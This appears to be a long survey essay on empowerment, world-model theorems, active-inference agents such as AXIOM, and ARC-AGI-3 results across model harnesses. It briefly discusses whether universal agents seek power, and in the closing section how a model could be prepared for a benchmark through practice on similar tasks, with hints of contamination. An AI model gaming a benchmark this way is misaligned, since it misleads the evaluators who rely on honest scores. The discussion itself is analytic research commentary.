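$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(z)}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z|s')}{p(z)}\right].$$

Empowerment is high when the result reveals which actions the agent took. It is $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats in an open room where each of four moves leads to a different square, and zero in a cell where no action changes anything. Variational empowerment replaces $p(z|s')$, which is hard to compute, with an approximation $q(z|s')$. This gives a lower bound on empowerment, and the shortfall is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

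The derivation has four main steps:

1. Turn AIXI's values into probabilities with a softmax, $p(a|h) \propto e^{Q^*_\xi(h,a)}$. The most valuable action is then also the most probable one.
2. Do the same with Self-AIXI's values to get $q$.
3. Use the optimal policy $\pi^*$ for $p(z|s')$ and the agent's self-model $\zeta$ for $q(z|s')$. Variational empowerment then equals empowerment minus the KL divergence of $\zeta$ from $\pi^*$.
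4. As Self-AIXI learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the divergence goes to zero, which maximises variational empowerment. The same divergence appears in Hayashi and Takahashi's free energy, so learning lowers that too.

The first step works for any list of numbers, because exponentiating them preserves their order. Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that minimises expected reward and so has the lowest possible intelligence score. If we put the negative of the twin's expected reward into the softmax, every later step still holds. The least intelligent agent would then also maximise variational empowerment once it could predict itself, so maximising variational empowerment can't explain what makes an agent intelligent.

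The softmax doesn't describe AIXI's behaviour either. If two actions are worth 0.9 and 0.5, the softmax gives the better one a probability of 0.60, while AIXI always takes it. The softmax is only a definition here, whereas in control as inference it follows from a stated likelihood or an entropy bonus.

The third step has a more serious problem. In the formula for empowerment, $p(z|s')$ is the probability of an action given its result, whereas a policy gives the probability of an action beforehand. In the open room, each move has a probability of ¼ in advance, but the agent's final position identifies its move with certainty, so $p(z|s')$ is 1. If we replace that 1 with ¼, the ratio in the formula becomes 1 and the empowerment of the open room falls from 1.39 to zero.

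Even if we grant the substitution, the fourth step only closes the gap between empowerment and its lower bound, and doesn't make the agent seek control. If the highest reward is in the locked cell, a reward maximiser will walk in and learn to predict itself perfectly. Its variational empowerment will then be zero, the most the cell allows. The derivation therefore doesn't support Hayashi and Takahashi's claim that universal agents seek power for its own sake, although they may still seek it to obtain reward.

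Hayashi and Takahashi add the divergence to the original Self-AIXI objective with a weight $\lambda$, and they note that setting $\lambda = 0$ recovers the original. With a positive $\lambda$, their formula also lowers the score of actions that the optimal policy takes more often than $\zeta$ predicts, so it pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. Unlike the expected free energy in active inference, their free energy has no distribution over preferred observations.

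AIXI has a kind of curiosity that comes from planning. The paper's first formula for AIXI leaves this out by averaging the best reward attainable in each environment, as if the agent were about to find out which one it was in. That formula scores staying put in the maze as high as looking at the cue. The paper's next formula, the standard one, scores looking at the cue higher.

### What a general agent must know

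Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, however its designers trained it. This contrasts with AIQI, which suggests that an agent can do without one. In the theorem, a world model is an estimate of the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for video generators and simulators, but the theorem does not require an agent to contain either.

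The theorem assumes a finite world with unchanging rules. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal made up of as many as $n$ subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, and its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

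The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and we ask the agent to get either at most $k$ openings in 100 pulls or more than $k$, using its first action to signal which it will attempt. As $k$ increases, a competent agent will switch from attempting more than $k$ to attempting at most $k$ when $k$ is near 70, which reveals the probability.

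For an event with probability 0.5, a perfect agent that handles 101 subgoals reveals the probability to within 0.07. An agent with half the best possible success rate reveals it to within 0.10. But if the probability is 0.01, the perfect agent's error can be as large as 0.014, so the agent need not represent the event as possible. The result also doesn't apply to agents that optimize only the next step. Such an agent can identify which of two levers is more likely to work without representing how likely either is to work.

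Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified extraction method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The researchers conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right if it means that a general agent must learn how its world works. The theorem doesn't show that designers must build in a separate world model, because an RL method without one could produce a policy that contains the information implicitly. It also doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. The theorem applies only to agents that accept arbitrary goals, so AIQI, which pursues one reward, is not a counterexample. Nor does the theorem prove that an agent rewarded only for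 collecting pebbles needs a world model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, and to some less general agents. The original result also assumes that every state remains reachable, which is harder to accept for the real world because it rules out death and permanent damage. Richens and colleagues add that an agent can reach every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent that must adapt when the environment changes does need to know this.

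### Whether learning from human data is intractable

If the argument by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) is correct, sufficiency in principle is of little practical use. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw perfect examples of situations and how people respond to them, and who can use any learning method, present or future. Dr. Ingenia must find a program of limited size that produces human-like responses slightly more often than chance, and the method needs only a modest probability of finding one.

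Their proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples with yes-or-no labels and a promise that one of two things is true: either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that telling these cases apart is intractable, which here means that no method can do it in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Like other results of this kind, his depends on an unproved assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could run it on the labelled examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A score better than chance would reveal the first case. Since no fast method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast learning method.

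They infer that scaling machine learning up to human-level situations would take "astronomical" resources, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like until someone tests it rigorously.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof runs it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on these examples. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that even learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable. It would imply the same about learning to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, although neural networks do this well.

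To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it includes the hard cases. For example, people can encrypt messages with pen and paper, and no learner could predict a good cipher's output without the key. Guerzhoy replies that hiding the key makes the task unnatural, and that including people's intermediate steps in the data could make learning much easier.

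A problem can be hard in the worst case while the instances people care about are easy. Deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once is intractable in general, but there is a fast method when each condition involves only two variables. Guerzhoy's objection shows that van Rooij and colleagues did not prove human-level AI infeasible. As Guerzhoy acknowledges, it doesn't prove human-level AI feasible either, because nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of the easy cases.

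The theorem rules out an efficient method that learns every pattern a short program could produce. A practical learner therefore has to favour some patterns over others, and it will succeed only if the world mostly contains the kind it favours. This supports the view that built-in assumptions matter, but those assumptions might be no more specific than those of an ordinary neural network. Even a valid proof about imitating people would not rule out other ways of reaching general intelligence. AlphaZero, for example, learned to win at Go without having to predict human moves.

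## Do information-seeking and built-in structure speed up learning?

No learner can be efficient on every possible pattern, but it can learn from less data by choosing informative actions or by starting with assumptions that fit its environment. Supporters of active inference recommend both, and recent experiments have compared active inference agents with RL agents given the same small amount of experience.

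### Seeking information while learning a world model

Nuijten and colleagues gave their grid-world planners most of the model in advance. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) instead use an agent that starts with random neural networks and has to learn from its own experience how the world changes and what it will observe.

The networks turn the current state and action into a list of features, $\phi$, and a final linear layer turns the features into a prediction. Only this last layer is Bayesian, meaning that the agent keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single best guess. That makes the information gain easy to calculate. Apart from constants, the cost of each step $t$ in a plan is

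$$\ell_t = -r(y_t) - \frac{d}{2}\ln\big(1 + \phi^\top S\,\phi\big) - I(y_t).$$

Here $r(y_t)$ is the reward for observation $y_t$, $d$ is the number of variables in the state, and the matrix $S$ records how uncertain the agent still is about each combination of features. The second term is the information the agent expects to gain from the step about how the world changes, and $I(y_t)$ is a similar term for the observation model. In a simplified case with a single feature equal to 1, three state variables and a standard prior, the second term is 1.04 nats before the agent has any data and 0.015 nats after 99 similar steps.

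Nuijten and de Vries hold the learned dynamics fixed during planning, which avoids the gambler's over-optimism and reduces the expected free energy (EFE) to reward plus an information bonus. An RL researcher could therefore fairly call the result model-based RL with an exploration bonus. The agent has no learned policy or value function. At every step, it simulates 16 possible 40-step futures, improves its plan by gradient descent and takes the plan's first action.

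The tests used four classic control problems. The agent has to swing up a hanging pendulum, drive a weak car out of a valley, swing the tip of a two-jointed arm (the acrobot) above a line, and swing up a pole on a moving cart. In each problem, the agent has to build up momentum first, and the reward stays constant until it gets near the goal.

The comparison includes three RL methods. PETS learns several neural world models and plans with them. MBPO uses short simulated runs to train a policy, and SAC learns a policy from real experience alone. Nuijten and de Vries also gave PETS a bonus for visiting situations where its models disagree, which they tuned separately for each problem. Every method had ten runs of ten episodes, with 3,000 to 5,000 steps in each run. The table shows the average share of the tenth episode that each method spent in the goal region.

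| Problem | EFE agent | Same agent, no information terms | PETS | PETS with tuned bonus | MBPO | SAC | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 23% | 0% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 21% | 0% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 3% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 42% | 30% | 8% | 5% |

The second and third columns give the clearest result because their agents differ only in the information terms. Without those terms, the agent does worse than random actions on three of the problems. If the goal is more than 40 steps away, every plan it can simulate earns the same reward, so it has no reason to move far from where it started. By the tenth episode on the acrobot, it had visited 0.2% of the cells in a grid of possible states, compared with 17% for the full agent.

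The information terms made no difference on the cart-pole, where random actions swing the pole through the upright position in half of all episodes. They also weren't needed when the reward rose steadily towards the goal, since the agent without them succeeded in all ten runs on both the pendulum and the cart-pole. Seeking information therefore helps when rewards are hard to find by accident, as on the 30-rung ladder.

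The mountain car result is weak because the simulation traps any car that passes the hilltop at the right-hand edge, inside the goal region, so even random actions score 32%. The EFE agent's score fell from 66% in the second episode to 38% in the tenth because it was trying to stop on the slope where its reward was highest.

Nuijten and de Vries originally planned to count successful runs, but changed the measure after the experiments because random actions met the acrobot's success criterion in most episodes. On the original measure, with ten extra runs, the agent beats PETS with a bonus by 20 successes to 10 on the mountain car, but only by 20 to 18 on the acrobot.

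The size of the lead over PETS is harder to interpret. On the cart-pole, the EFE agent without its information terms scores 89% and PETS without a bonus scores 42%. Neither seeks information, so something else in the design must cause that gap. PETS plans 25 steps ahead and updates its models once per episode, whereas the EFE agent plans 40 steps ahead and retrains every 100 steps, or three to five times per episode. These differences could also explain part of the gap on the pendulum. A cleaner test would put PETS's bonus into the EFE agent's planner.

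As in the covered coin example, the scale of the agent's preferences determines how heavily it weighs exploration. The same scale worked on all four problems. The researchers varied the weight on three of them, and the agent succeeded in every run when information gain had 0.1, 0.3 or 1 times its usual weight. At ten times the usual weight, only four of six pendulum runs and two of six cart-pole runs succeeded, because some agents kept exploring instead of holding the goal.

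That tolerance is useful, because PETS did best with a bonus weight of 10 on the pendulum and 1 on the mountain car, and both weights made it fail in all six cart-pole runs. But Nuijten and de Vries expect the right scale to change on larger problems, because the information gain grows with the number of variables and the reward doesn't.

They call the work a proof of concept. Each observation is only two to six numbers, and they give the agent the reward function, so it doesn't have to learn what counts as success. The model also assumes smooth motion. When they put walls close to the cart, every method failed in all six runs because the model couldn't represent the collisions.

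### A world model made of objects

Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) rely much more on built-in assumptions in *AXIOM*. Da Costa and colleagues cited their object-based game-playing agent, also called AXIOM, in support of built-in structure. The agent, from the company VERSES, has no neural networks. Its designers instead assume that objects mostly move in simple ways and occasionally affect each other.

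The world model has four parts. In a game like Pong, the first groups pixels by colour and position into objects, such as a ball and two paddles. The second sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one ball also applies to an identical one. The third keeps a library of simple motions, each a linear rule for how an object moves from one frame to the next, such as "three pixels right and two down". The fourth predicts the next motion and reward from the object's position, its nearest neighbour and the player's action. It can learn, for example, that a ball touching a paddle will switch to a different motion.

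All four parts are mixture models, which explain data as coming from a collection of simple components. AXIOM adds a component when none of the existing ones explains a new observation $y$ well enough:

$$\max_c\ \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(y\,|\,\theta_c)\big] \;<\; \ln p_0(y) + \ln \alpha .$$

The left side is the score of the best existing component, where $\theta_c$ stands for the parameters of component $c$. On the right, $p_0(y)$ is the probability density of the observation under an empty component, and $\alpha$ sets how readily the model adds components. If $p_0(y)$ is 0.05 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, AXIOM adds a component when the best existing one gives the observation a density below about 0.005. AXIOM can therefore learn something from a single event.

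This would eventually fill the model with near-duplicates. Every 500 frames, AXIOM therefore considers merging pairs of components in its fourth part, and keeps a merge if it doesn't lower the evidence lower bound for predicting rewards and motions. For example, the agent may have lost one point when the ball went off the bottom of the screen on the left, and another when it went off on the right. Merging the two components gives a rule that also covers the middle, where the agent has never lost a ball.

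To choose an action, AXIOM simulates 512 plans of up to 32 steps and scores each by expected reward plus 0.1 times information gain.

### Ten games in 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten simple arcade games. An agent gets 10,000 steps in each game, about 12 minutes of human play. It usually gains a point for success, such as catching a fruit, and loses one for failure, such as hitting a car. They compared AXIOM with DreamerV3 and with BBF, a relatively data-efficient RL agent that has no world model. The table gives total reward over the 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs, for these agents and three altered versions of AXIOM.

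| Game | AXIOM | No information term | No merging | Contact distance supplied | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −87 | −76 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 8 | 34 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −34 | −18 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −67 | −22 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 165 | 234 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 141 | 209 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | 45 | 189 | −26 | −21 |
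| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 48 | 231 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 197 | 192 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −45 | −38 | −96 | −55 |
| Sum of the ten | 712 | 849 | 371 | 935 | 15 | 21 |

AXIOM had the highest average of the three main agents in six games and tied for the highest in two. It came last in Cross and Drive, so Heins and colleagues' description of its results as better or on par in every game overstates them. Its lead in Gold and Hunt is very large. After 100,000 steps in Hunt, BBF had only reached the level that AXIOM reached after 10,000, and DreamerV3 was still close to random play. In Gold, both improved over the longer run but levelled off below AXIOM.

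AXIOM is also much smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But AXIOM's planning took another 252 to 534 milliseconds per step, and BBF doesn't plan. A full run took about half an hour for AXIOM or BBF and two and a half hours for DreamerV3.

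The explicit objects make the model easy to inspect and edit. When the researchers changed every colour halfway through a run, AXIOM often treated the objects as new types and did worse until it had relearned how they behaved. Telling it to identify objects by shape alone prevented the drop in games such as Explode, where shape is enough to tell the objects apart, but didn't help in Fruits, where the fruit and the dangerous rocks have the same shape. BBF's performance didn't drop after either kind of change, though it may not have learned enough by then for a drop to occur.

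### A benchmark that matches the agent

VERSES designed both AXIOM and the games. Its blog post *AXIOM* lists the rules every game follows. Objects are single-coloured shapes that move in straight segments. They affect each other only when they touch or come very close, at most one interaction happens per frame, and any reward arrives in the same frame as the event that caused it. These are almost exactly the assumptions in AXIOM's four mixture models. VERSES acknowledges that the agent's success "stems precisely from this alignment".

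The company avoided Atari games, the usual test, because researchers can't easily change their rules to see how an agent adapts, and because some of the games have awkward quirks. In Kaboom!, for instance, the player loses a life long after missing the bombs responsible. It is reasonable to want a test without such quirks, but consequences in the real world are often delayed too, so a general agent needs to cope with them.

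Atari games would still be the obvious next test. VERSES's earlier post *Achieving Human-Level Atari Gameplay with Object-Centric Priors and Active Inference* reported that a similar agent played Pong almost perfectly after 10,000 steps, though results varied between runs. It gave figures only for Pong. VERSES planned to leave out games with very rare rewards or long storylines, arguing that people can't learn them in 12 minutes either. Heins and colleagues later left Atari and Minecraft to future work.

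The closest thing to a replication is a rerun by Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025), in *Verses' AXIOM*. They obtained nearly the same scores for AXIOM and similar ones for DreamerV3, which scored higher than AXIOM in Cross, Drive and Impact. AXIOM was faster per step in all ten games. They describe their report as independent, but VERSES published it and Agrawal worked there. The rerun supports the original figures, but it used the same ten games, so it doesn't show whether the method works elsewhere. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) cites AXIOM's results in "simplified Atari-style games" but doesn't repeat the experiment.

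### Which ingredient produces the gains

AXIOM's advantage could come from its variational objective, its information term or its built-in structure. The information term is the easiest to rule out, because removing it raised the average score in eight of the ten games, although many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

But a higher score doesn't always mean better play. In Cross, where the player has to get across a busy road, the agent without the information term lost few points because it stopped trying after a few collisions. The full agent kept walking into cars because collisions were informative. In Explode, the information term affected behaviour only for the first few hundred steps. Heins and colleagues expect it to matter more in games where exploration is hard, and the results of Nuijten and de Vries support that.

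The variational objective can't explain AXIOM's lead by itself either, because DreamerV3 also trains its world model on a form of free energy. The difference might come partly from how AXIOM minimises it, updating its beliefs with exact formulas, one frame at a time, whereas DreamerV3 trains a large network by gradient descent on stored experience. None of the ablations tests this. In the control experiments, every version of the EFE agent also learned its model from the same variational bound, so those results isolate only the effect of the information terms.

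That leaves structure as the most likely cause, though the evidence for it is indirect. The sum of AXIOM's scores rose from 712 to 935 when the designers supplied the distance at which objects interact instead of having AXIOM learn it. They had to tune this distance to the game, so it is extra built-in knowledge. Removing the merging step cut the sum to 371, mostly because the agent could no longer apply what it had learned in one part of the screen to another. Even then, AXIOM scored far higher overall than BBF and DreamerV3. But Heins and colleagues never removed the most important assumption, that the world consists of objects. To test its effect, they could give DreamerV3 the positions of the objects, or add games in which objects follow curved paths and attract each other from a distance. If structure is responsible, the first change should help DreamerV3 and the second should hurt AXIOM.

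This makes AXIOM better evidence for built-in structure than for the view that minimising free energy is enough. It learned quickly from little experience, but the assumptions its designers built in would lower its score under Chollet's formula. Building them in may still be worthwhile, because assumptions about objects and continuous motion apply to many tasks and are the kind Chollet recommends including. Heins and colleagues would like future versions to discover them from data.

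### Larger tasks and robots

Researchers have applied active inference to more realistic robotics tasks, again with a lot of help from designers. Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, used it to control a simulated household robot with wheels and an arm. In one task, the robot has to take a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed fridge, and put both on a table. They report that the robot beat the best earlier methods on all three benchmark tasks without any training beforehand. Those methods had used RL to train separate skills.

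The robot builds a three-dimensional map of its surroundings by variational inference as it moves. If it fails to pick something up, it tries again from another direction. But the designers specified which skills it has, how its joints and wheels move, and where to find the objects. They also used A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, instead of active inference to plan routes between rooms. The result shows that active inference can coordinate a complicated robot whose designers have already described much of the problem, but not that an agent could learn that description for itself.

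*Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) describes a physical robot that learns more of its model. Its neural world model is trained on recordings that people collected with the robot. A second, more abstract model predicts the results of whole movements, so the robot has fewer possibilities to compare. In the experiments, the robot handles several objects and takes exploratory actions when the situation is uncertain. The paper names two obstacles to using the approach on real robots: planning takes a lot of computation, and a good enough model is hard to learn.

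Hashash, Thomas and colleagues, including Friston, make a more ambitious proposal in *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026). A robot or car would follow its trained policy until its predictions fail, then use active inference to reason about what to do and learn from the outcome. In a simulated driving task, this improved inference efficiency by more than 36% compared with two RL methods. One simulated task can't establish a scaling law, which would require measurements over a wide range of model sizes or amounts of experience.

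Researchers have tested RL agents with learned world models, such as DreamerV3, on a much wider range of tasks. Planning far ahead is still one of the difficulties for active inference, because the EFE agent can't detect a goal beyond its 40 simulated steps. Nuijten and de Vries suggest stacking planners, much as LeCun proposes for JEPAs, but a higher planner makes fewer decisions and so has less to learn from. In their early tests, a third level learned nothing useful within 100 episodes.

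## Can trained models master unfamiliar tasks?

AXIOM learned simple games quickly because its designers had built in a lot of knowledge about how such games work. Large pretrained models start without that built-in knowledge, and their critics expected them to do badly at tasks their training hadn't prepared them for. ARC-AGI-3, the latest benchmark in the series that began with Chollet's puzzles, tests this with 135 small video games in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

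### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which Chollet co-founded, describes the benchmark in a technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes between moves, so fast reflexes don't help. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and require only basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and collide. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player should have learned by then.

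The benchmark tests four abilities: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. The player has to find out what the controls do, build a model that predicts the results of its actions, and work out what counts as winning. It then has to plan how to win and revise the plan when something unexpected happens. Working out the goal is the unusual part, because the only sign of success is that the next level appears.

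Random play makes almost no progress, because the developers required that a million random moves not solve any level after the first. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest was a small neural network that used RL to learn which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, largely by trying as many actions as it could.

To set a human standard, the foundation tested 486 members of the public, who also received no instructions. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least one person finished each game, not that a typical person could finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

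The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2 .$$

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. An agent that takes 100 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 would score $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. In official runs, however, the agent has to stop after five times the baseline, so it would be cut off at 50 actions and wouldn't earn the 1%.

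Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, earns a quarter of the credit on the fourth because it takes twice as many actions, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × ¼) / 15, or 47%.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two newer models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models usually identified what an action did but didn't infer a rule of the game from it. They also misidentified new games as old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly concluding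 that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

Scores then rose quickly. The table covers the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and lists results from two harnesses separately. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

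| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figure for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports the standard scores of the three later models in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. The score it lists for Gemini 4 Argon is the adapter score, so the Fable score probably is too.

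In a like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, an enormous improvement in less than two months. Many news reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead, but those scores came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

### Learning the rules as efficiently as people

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, because a model that eventually solved a game might still need far more exploration than a person. Brute-force methods did need far more, but the best models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have figured out how a game works.

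The technical report also argued in April that a model's ability to reason, unlike a person's, is limited by its knowledge of the subject. Astra's results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of this view. The prediction that pretrained models can't learn new rules efficiently has failed, at least for short games with fixed rules.

However, the benchmark counts only actions, so thinking longer between moves does not lower a model's score. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it.

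Chollet's definition also takes prior knowledge into account, and Astra had learned from a vast amount of data before it saw its first game. People bring a lifetime of experience and whatever evolution has given them, and nobody has a good way to compare their prior knowledge with Astra's. So although Astra needs less experience of a new game than people do, this doesn't establish that it is more intelligent by Chollet's formula.

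### Whether the structure was learned or built in

Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up as it played. In one game it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. Elsewhere it listed which button operated which part, or recorded where its character was, which way it faced and whether it was carrying anything.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model run its own code. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

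These notes and programs describe objects, their properties and the rules that connect them, much as Lake and colleagues recommended in 2017. Critics of general-purpose learning can take this as confirmation. Chollet had long argued that larger models would not be enough, and The Decoder reports that he expected future AI to combine deep learning with symbolic reasoning. Supporters of prediction plus RL can reply that Astra is a trained model that produced the symbols itself.

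The critics seem to be right that successful players represent these games as objects and rules, but, as their opponents argue, designers evidently don't have to supply those representations in advance. Friston and colleagues gave their agent 81 possible rules for its puzzle, and AlexNot needed a library of operations for its symbolic search. Astra had neither in the standard harness and still scored 62.7%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation too.

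People still contributed to this structure indirectly, because models like these learn from text in which people have already worked out algebra, programming and how to test a hypothesis. An agent trained without human data, of the kind Ineffable Intelligence wants to build, would have to discover those tools itself, and ARC-AGI-3 gives no evidence that it could.

The need for built-in structure can change, as GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games show. The model scored 13.3% with the standard harness and 38.3% when OpenAI preserved its reasoning and condensed its history. Zeng, Wang and colleagues got 95.35% from the same model in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, requires a model to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan.

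The Schema score is generous because the public games are easier than the private ones, anybody can study them, and the team reran low-scoring games with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. But Sol's weights hadn't changed, so it was evidently able to build good models of these games when its harness required it. Two months later, Astra built such models without a harness that required them.

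The ARC Prize Foundation had expected something like this. Its technical report notes that people first had GPT-3 write out its reasoning as an outside technique for getting better answers, and that OpenAI later trained models to reason this way. Designers may have to supply a procedure one year that models have learned by the next. This weakens any argument for built-in structure that rests only on current models' failures.

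### Whether memory is a further ingredient

Astra's two scores differ by 37 points although the model is the same, so the adapter must supply something important. OpenAI explained in July that the standard harness had been discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Even at one character per square, that limit leaves room for at most 42 pictures of the grid, and a later level can take 50 actions.

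Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games and cut the text it produced to about a sixth. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. It has reported both kinds of score since September.

Astra's results suggest that preserved reasoning explains only part of the improvement. Its score rose from 35.2% with the standard harness to 96.7% with the adapter, even though its reasoning effort was set to "none" and it should have had little private reasoning to preserve. Much of the benefit presumably came from having a usable record of the game.

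An agent cannot work out a rule from evidence it has forgotten. Supporters of RL and variational inference can treat the adapter as part of the setting in which a trained model works, while critics can fairly call it an additional ingredient, because neither training objective provides it. But it is a very general ingredient, since it keeps and condenses a record and contains no knowledge of objects, mazes or how games usually work.

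Training also seems able to replace some of it. Under the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November. The rise may come partly from better notes and partly from better reasoning about each picture. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness, because it provides all the necessary information and lets the model decide what to write down.

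The adapter's memory helps a model within a game but doesn't change its weights. Lasting memory, which would let the model use what it learned in one task months later in another, is a separate problem. Still, ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can learn new rules without further training. Prediction and reward shaped its weights beforehand, and during a game it learns by writing and rereading text.

### What Astra's score can show about its training

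OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which fits the view that prediction plus RL is enough. But OpenAI has not fully disclosed how it trained the model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more data, better rewards, a different architecture or practice on similar games. They therefore can't infer from the score that any particular training recipe is sufficient.

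Practice on similar games would matter most for the dispute about unfamiliar tasks. The technical report explains how a developer could prepare a model for a benchmark without seeing the hidden tests. The developer has a model invent similar tasks, solve them and check the solutions, then trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, little in the real test is new to the model.

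The foundation believes that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, whether deliberately or not. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the code or the benchmark. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but doesn't rule it out.

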